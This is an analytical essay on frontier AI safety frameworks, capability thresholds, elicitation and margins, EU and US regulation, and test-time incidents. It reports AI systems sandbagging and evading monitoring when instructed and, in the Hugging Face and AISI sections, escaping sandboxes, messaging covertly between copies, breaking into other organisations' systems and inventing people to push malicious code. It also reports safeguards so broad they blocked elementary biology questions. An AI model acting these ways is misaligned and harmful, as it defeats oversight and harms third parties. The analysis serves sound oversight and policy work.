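OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risk of "severe harm" from AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the laboratory work through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage before release.

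OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can order a closer study, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory trial. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow similar steps. The table compares the three.

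| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 (April 2025) |
| Lower biology threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known types of weapon | Help that creates a material risk of "significant" harm | Meaningful help for novices with known threats |
| Higher biology threshold | Can stand in for the rare experts needed to design new weapons | Help that adds expected harm on a "severe" scale | Lets experts create new threats, or does all the laboratory work itself |
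| Allowance for what tests miss | No fixed margin | Alert thresholds below the critical level | Treats test results as a lower bound |
| When it assesses again | Every three to six months, and for a significantly more capable model | When a new version's gains could undermine the earlier case for safety | When a new model or a change in how people can use one might cross a threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body | Company leadership |

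### Safety margins

A model can pass its tests and then reach a critical capability level before the next round, as training continues or people build better scaffolds. Google DeepMind therefore sets alert thresholds low enough that a model should trigger one before it could reach the critical level between assessments.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, put a number on the margin: a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. Anthropic measures the growth of its models in effective compute, which also counts improvements in efficiency, so using three times as much compute three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. If a developer keeps a sixfold margin and tests after every fourfold increase, the margin just before the next test is down to:

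6 / 4 = 1.5

This remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover everything the testers missed and users add later. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, so a single good scaffold could use up the whole margin.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. Its staff instead had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company also began to allow six months of post-training improvements between full assessments, up from three, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to develop better tests. The sixfold buffer was probably somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least check whether Anthropic had kept to it, which they can't do with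 a standard of "far enough".

Google DeepMind still refers to a safety buffer but gives no figure for it. The company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. If a model triggers an alert but assessors conclude that it is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold is too sensitive, but a company could suppress a correct alert in the same way.

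The companies also differ in how they interpret a negative result. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available scaffolds, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" for serious harm. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how likely the tests were to find those capabilities if the model had them.

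### What a negative result leaves

Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and their test would find the ability 70% of the time if it were there. The chance that remains after a negative result, worked out as before, is:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

With a test that finds the ability 95% of the time, it is about 1.2%.

The company then has to decide whether to add safeguards against an ability that the model probably lacks. They are worth their cost if:

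remaining chance × loss averted > cost of the safeguards

The loss averted is the average loss that the safeguards would prevent if the model had the ability. In an invented example, a model with the ability has a 0.5% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster that the safeguards would stop, so the loss averted is $1 billion. The safeguards are worth 7% of this, or $70 million, after the weaker test and about $12 million after the stronger one. If they cost $20 million, the company should add them after the weaker test but not after the stronger one. They stop being worth their cost once the test's detection rate exceeds about 92%.

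Assessors rarely know their test's detection rate, so they may want a second test. This helps if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If two independent tests would each detect the capability 70% of the time and both find nothing, the remaining chance that the model has it would be about 2.2%. If both tests use the same poor scaffold, the second adds very little.

The detection rate matters less when the possible loss far exceeds the cost of the safeguards. If they averted a loss of $10 billion instead of $1 billion, they would be worth $120 million even after the stronger test, so the company should add them either way. This is the best argument for precaution with biological weapons, where the potential losses are enormous and a filter affects a fairly small share of users.

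Safeguards can be expensive to run, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring its own models for dangerous behaviour uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Filters can also block users' legitimate work.

### Releases under doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower biology threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if it had ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough away, so it applied the safeguards. They included programs called classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and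 answers, bounties for people who found ways around them, and tighter security against theft of the model's parameters.

OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

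In both cases, the tests were inconclusive and the companies chose to apply safeguards. Later evidence suggests that the danger may have been smaller than they feared. Opus 4 was among the models that gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks of the laboratory trial, though a moderate effect remains possible. Like fire insurance on a house that never burns down, a precaution can be worth taking even if the danger turns out not to exist.

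Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations was different because tests had already shown that the model could write working exploits. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack, so less depends on how well the filters work. It also keeps the model from many people who would have used it to defend their own systems.

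Anthropic then turned restricted access into a regular arrangement. According to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Paying customers get Fable, which has extra safeguards, while vetted partners in cybersecurity and biological research get Mythos. At release, Fable's safeguards were so broad that they sent even elementary biology questions to an older model.

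Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed the lower biology threshold but not the higher one, and gentic.news reports that the company applied protective measures for both. The LessWrong essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that this kind of threshold biases the decision towards "not crossed", because it describes a complete ability and any missing evidence counts against a crossing. The essay proposes that companies fix intermediate levels in advance. Partial evidence would then trigger stronger measures, and a company that didn't want to take them would have to explain why.

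Google DeepMind has moved partly in this direction. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels", which apply to significant risks below its critical levels. So far they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control, but not hacking.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher biology threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt seems justified. Anthropic defines the threshold as the point at which a well-funded team could design and use a new weapon with a model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Nobody can test this directly, so it took expert judgment to conclude from the low feasibility scores in Anthropic's biology exercise that the model had not crossed the threshold.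 Low scores for one model also do not rule out a large improvement in the next.

### The first model above a critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

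OpenAI resolved the doubt with more testing. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the threshold and released it two days later.

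By then the uncertainty was about the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Requests that Astra did not refuse still had to get past classifiers and account monitoring, and OpenAI at first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. It judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not quantify the remaining risk or the level it would accept.

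On paper, the framework was stricter about this situation. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had noted that the responses to Critical models were still unspecified. On August 18, OpenAI was still saying that it would make the update.

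OpenAI's halt was partial. It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after AI agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It held back its largest training run until August 28 and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. This was a real sacrifice, and few companies in any industry voluntarily delay their most important product. But OpenAI wrote the stricter standards after learning that it might need them, and then decided for itself whether Astra met them.

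The next decision may be harder if the model hides its abilities during tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when researchers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI had not found Astra doing this unprompted, and in other tests Astra respected restrictions better than Sol. If a later model did hide its abilities unprompted, a test that assessors believed would find an ability 95% of the time might find it much less often. The framework addresses sandbagging by using elicitation methods that overcome it or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

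### Companies as judges of their own models

The Michael Dukakis Institute acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about Astra, but objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set their own thresholds and assess their own models against them. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an obvious reason to conclude that it is safe enough, and can change its rules if they would prevent the model's release.

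METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve companies had provisions for updating their policies, but only eight had conditions for halting development and seven covered elicitation, which means drawing out a model's capabilities during testing.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It concedes that this situation has not arisen yet. Mowshowitz objects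 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic has also revised individual thresholds, changing the higher biology threshold in May 2026 and the one for automated AI research in April and again in July. In July it decided that a model would not cross the research threshold if AI progress was steady overall, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. This is coherent, but it makes the threshold harder to cross.

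The argument for flexible rules is that fixed ones soon go out of date. In the spring of 2026, ExploitBench clearly separated the best models, but by September Astra had a perfect score. A framework that had named ExploitBench as its permanent test would have needed a different test within months. In 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring tests that it had specified in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

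This is a convincing argument for changing tests, but a much weaker one for changing how much risk a company accepts. Better science can show that a test is poor or that a threshold describes the wrong ability, but not that a company should tolerate more danger because a competitor does. A revision made before testing a model is also easier to trust than one made after seeing the results. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can see when it moved a threshold and read its explanation.

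All three frameworks let competitors' behaviour affect the decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must then announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may treat a comparable public model's weak safeguards as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve a decision that relies heavily on this kind of argument. These clauses are reasonable for a single release, but risk can build up over several releases because the baseline moves.

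### What outside evaluators change

Outside evaluators could correct some of this, because they have less reason to want a model released. But the frameworks give them a limited role. OpenAI brings in independent testers if they are available and it decides a model needs deeper testing. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

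It is also unclear how often companies act on what outside evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026) examines 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and other evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 179 pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

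Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings with no recorded response, because the researchers counted a response only if the company had made it public and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw privately, or without naming the evaluator, would be counted as not having responded. Companies may have good security reasons for saying little about a flaw, but outsiders can't tell a private fix from no fix, which makes it hard to rely on outside evaluation as a check.

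Companies have recently begun to offer evaluators more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside OpenAI to assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of such access useful.

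The negative-test calculation implies that an outside test changes the estimate of risk only if it could find something the company's own tests would miss. Evaluators will probably add little if they get a week with the public version of a model and it refuses whenever they ask about something dangerous. They can add much more if they get a version without refusals, permission to fine-tune it, a large token budget and enough time before the release date. They also need to publish how they elicited the model's abilities, so that readers can judge how much a negative result should lower the estimate of risk.

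Even good evidence won't affect a release if nobody has to act on it. The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to respond would require a company to say what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing, so that someone else could check. The company could still disagree with the evaluator.

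## What laws and official agreements require

The EU, three American states and the White House have rules or agreements on how companies should manage the risks of their most advanced models. Most of these rules and agreements require a company to have a method for managing risk and to disclose it. The EU also sets a standard for how good the method has to be.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which mostly means models above the compute threshold. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these binding duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Article 55 doesn't specify how hard testers must try to elicit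 an ability or how much risk is acceptable.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details a procedure that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, and even following the Code isn't conclusive proof. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

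### Listing the risks and testing for them

A company that has signed the Code starts by listing the systemic risks its model could create. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The company also looks for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. It can't skip tests for hacking on the grounds that its model is a writing assistant, which a developer could have done under the 2021 draft.

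The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, either in numbers or with a word such as "moderate". It must draw on tests of the model and on other evidence, such as past incidents and interviews with experts. Some of the testing must be open-ended, aimed at "identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is the Code's main provision for latent capabilities that nobody has thought to list. It is useful, but it is hard to say when open-ended testing has gone on long enough.

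Samwald and colleagues require tests of known dangers to elicit the model's capabilities well enough to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of sandbagging. Testers can adjust the inference compute, scaffold, tools and prompts, and can fine-tune the model. They must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario. Their setup must also match how people will probably use the model, including the kinds of software already built around similar models.

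This comes close to Redwood Research's condition that testers should be at least as capable as the attackers. But the company writes the scenarios, so it also chooses the attackers. If its hacking scenario features a lone amateur, its testers only have to be as capable as that amateur. The Code is much more specific about people who might steal a model's parameters, describing one such group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A similar description of people who might misuse a model would make it harder for a company to get a reassuring result by assuming a weak attacker.

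Test teams must also have enough staff, computing power and time and, where they need it, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests. That is enough for many automated tests, but the laboratory trial with novices took twice as long.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies reported with the Code's elicitation requirements. It recorded measures such as giving the model five attempts in weapons-related tests and using flexible token limits in hacking tests. Five attempts test a model more thoroughly than one, but an attacker who can retry easily may make hundreds.

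### The safety margin

Next, the company compares its estimates with criteria it has set itself. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria are tiers of capability, like the thresholds in company safety frameworks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will reach a higher tier.

The company must include a safety margin when it makes the comparison. According to Samwald and colleagues, the margin should allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", for under-elicitation, and for people getting around the safeguards. These are the main ways latent capabilities make a test result too reassuring. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

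It is easy to make the margin too small. Suppose a company sets a tier at completing 24 steps of the 32-step network attack that AISI uses, and its model completes 16 steps with 10 million tokens. A margin of eight steps looks comfortable. But AISI found that a budget of 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and a gain of that size would take the model past the tier:

16 × 1.59 ≈ 25 steps

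The company would then have used up its whole margin before anyone built a better scaffold. It must describe its margins to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would fail. The regulator can therefore at least see why the company judged a model to be far enough from a tier.

A company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. Formally, uncertainty about the risks is a reason not to release a model, but the company that wants to release it also sets the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the model is within it.

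### Reports and reassessments

The company must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes the test results, an explanation of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A regulator can use the samples to spot cases where the model failed because a tool was broken, but five samples may miss them. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the runs, the chance that five samples include at least one of those runs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

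A signatory doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first sends an interim report justifying the release. The AI Office may then receive the detailed test results about three weeks after users get the model.

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a model that has changed through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If a deliberate change to a model requires an update, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant about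 the model has changed.

This is one of the better parts of the Code, because it covers most of the ways models have gained abilities after release. Scaffolds that outsiders build and publish are harder to deal with. The company must monitor what happens to its model, perhaps by following public forums and software repositories, but it only has to respond within a "reasonable" time after it learns of the problem.

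### Outside evaluators

Signatories must normally also have independent evaluators test the model, with adequate time and access. If a signatory can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

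The company also has to tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluations influenced its decision. This is weaker than a duty to fix whatever evaluators find, but it creates a record that a regulator can check. It is less clear who counts as a qualified evaluator, and the European Commission was still planning a workshop on that question for July 2026.

A company can skip these outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or one that was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

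Cheap benchmarks are the tests most likely to miss a latent capability. For example, when asked plain questions, the largest and smallest versions of GPT-3 looked almost equally weak at word problems. The exemption would not have applied in that case because the models differed so much in size, but a company might not realise that a small change in training method matters.

### Enforcement since August 2026

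For the first year of these duties, the EU depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

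On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for a model's parameters and source code, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. With the parameters, evaluators can fine-tune the model or use an unsafe copy to estimate rare failures. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider doesn't see how the Commission tests the model.

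The Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies by August 26, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. The larger group of companies had not published summaries of their training data, and the Commission asked them about that and about copyright. The other set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Commission has not named the companies that received it, but they include some of the most advanced developers. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) says such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

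Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. The cases concern break-ins at other organisations by models being tested, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, companies may have to answer for what a model does before they release it.

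The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, argues that the office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, since thoroughly eliciting even one model's capabilities takes a lot of work. The office can also get help from insiders through a confidential whistleblower tool, which KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* mentions. Whistleblowers may know that a company's tests were weak even when its report doesn't show it.

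### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summary must explain how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require outside evaluation, and it sets no standard for elicitation. A company with a vague framework can therefore comply fairly easily.

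New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, and the EU's Code allows between two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health.

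Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How well these audits find latent capabilities will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only checks that a company ran the tests in its framework may approve tests with a poor scaffold, while one who reruns some of them with better elicitation could find an ability that the company missed. Annual audits are also infrequent for a field that can produce several new frontier models in a year.

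The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than New York's. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the New York maximum equals about ten minutes of sales and the EU maximum about eleven days.

Companies can meet many of these requirements with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU's Code but also on SB 53. If companies write their frameworks to the stricter standard, Californians may benefit from European rules on elicitation that their state doesn't have.

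### Federal agreements and proposals

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. Developers can decline its tests of models' hacking ability, which date from August 2026. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They are Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta, which is part of the Accord but refused to sign the EU's Code. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might use, are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

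In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and that it give the government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would give evaluators two or three times as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code, and might be enough time for a short trial with human participants. None of these proposals is law, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

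David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford. This is a reasonable worry whenever a company proposes rules for its own industry. But the plan applies to frontier developers, so it would bind Anthropic and its largest competitors first, and a power to block training could cost Anthropic a great deal. The worry is stronger if the companies also write the tests, as they largely do now.

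### Who could stop a release

The table compares these rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Standard for testing | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | State-of-the-art evaluation | An order from the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Elicitation that matches likely attackers | The company's own finding that the risk is unacceptable |
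| California, SB 53 | Binding | The developer's own framework | No direct power, only penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The developer's own framework | Mainly the threat of fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding from 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer's own framework, with outside audits | Mainly the threat of penalties or a bad audit |
| Federal hacking tests | Voluntary | Government tests | The company's own decision |
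| White House Accord | Voluntary | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | The company's own decision |
| Amodei's plan | Proposed | Compulsory outside testing | A government block on training |

The European Commission has two ways to keep a model off the EU market. Article 93 of the AI Act allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. It may first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers safety commitments, the Commission can make them binding. Under its rules of July 2026, the Commission can also act urgently, before it opens formal proceedings, to prevent a company from making a model available. This requires a risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence must show on first examination that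 the company broke the law.

The second condition matters a good deal for latent capabilities. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model can attack power grids, but the company's tests found nothing. If the company tested carelessly, it may have broken its duty to use state-of-the-art methods, and the Commission has grounds to act. If it tested well and still missed the ability, the Commission may find an infringement much harder to show. The Commission's emergency power therefore depends partly on what counts as good elicitation, which is described mainly in a voluntary code.

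The Commission also may not see the detailed test results until after release, so it would need another source of evidence to act before then. A recall after release would come too late for an open-weight model that people have already copied.

Amodei's plan would allow a government to intervene earlier, during training. Officials would have to judge an unfinished model using forecasts and tests of partly trained versions. Forecasts are least reliable for abilities that no existing model has shown, so the government would rarely use this power unless it acted without firm evidence, which would sometimes mean blocking harmless models.

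## Harm during testing, and correction after release

A model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was only testing broke into another company's systems. Amodei's plan would let a government step in while a company is still training a model. After release, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still limit the harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

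OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release. To see their true ability, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards, including the classifiers that block hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the models off the internet.

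According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet on July 8 and searched for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. From July 11 to 13, without any person directing them, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

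Copies of the models working on different tasks had also found a way to leave each other messages, which they used to share login details and discoveries. OpenAI believes this let them do far more than any one copy could have done alone. A test that scores each copy on its own task doesn't measure what a group of copies can do.

Impossible tasks made things worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed. The missing safeguards also contributed. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks the infrastructure around an ExploitGym test, and found that adding the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Testing the models in the set-up that best revealed their ability was therefore also much more dangerous.

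OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw a model exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to find similar behaviour in an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, while the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know how significant the messages were.

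### Containing an ability that nobody has measured

A sandbox has to contain a model whose abilities the developer is still testing. If the sandbox is built only for abilities the model has already shown, a latent ability may defeat it. Developers therefore have to base containment on a pessimistic forecast of the model's abilities, and loosen it once they have test results.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar misjudgment in the same month. Across 122 runs, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge with open internet access and without the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,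 and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The rate of ten runs in 122 should not be applied to ordinary use, because the settings were unusual and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The more useful finding is that AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, in its words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In effect, its decision to allow access relied on an outdated estimate of what the models could do.

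Cutting off a model's internet access entirely would be safer but would make the test less realistic. Real attackers can download tools, and a model that can't may fail a task it could otherwise do. The best compromise is probably to let the model reach only a short list of approved sites through a monitored connection.

American security and standards agencies recommend this in ten voluntary practices published on October 16, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI). The practices cover cases where an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks limits set by its operator. The agencies also ask developers to shut agents down when monitoring fails and to share near misses with the government. Four days earlier, AISI had published *Towards technical best practice for frontier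 AI development*, which covers the practices it thinks developers need most urgently.

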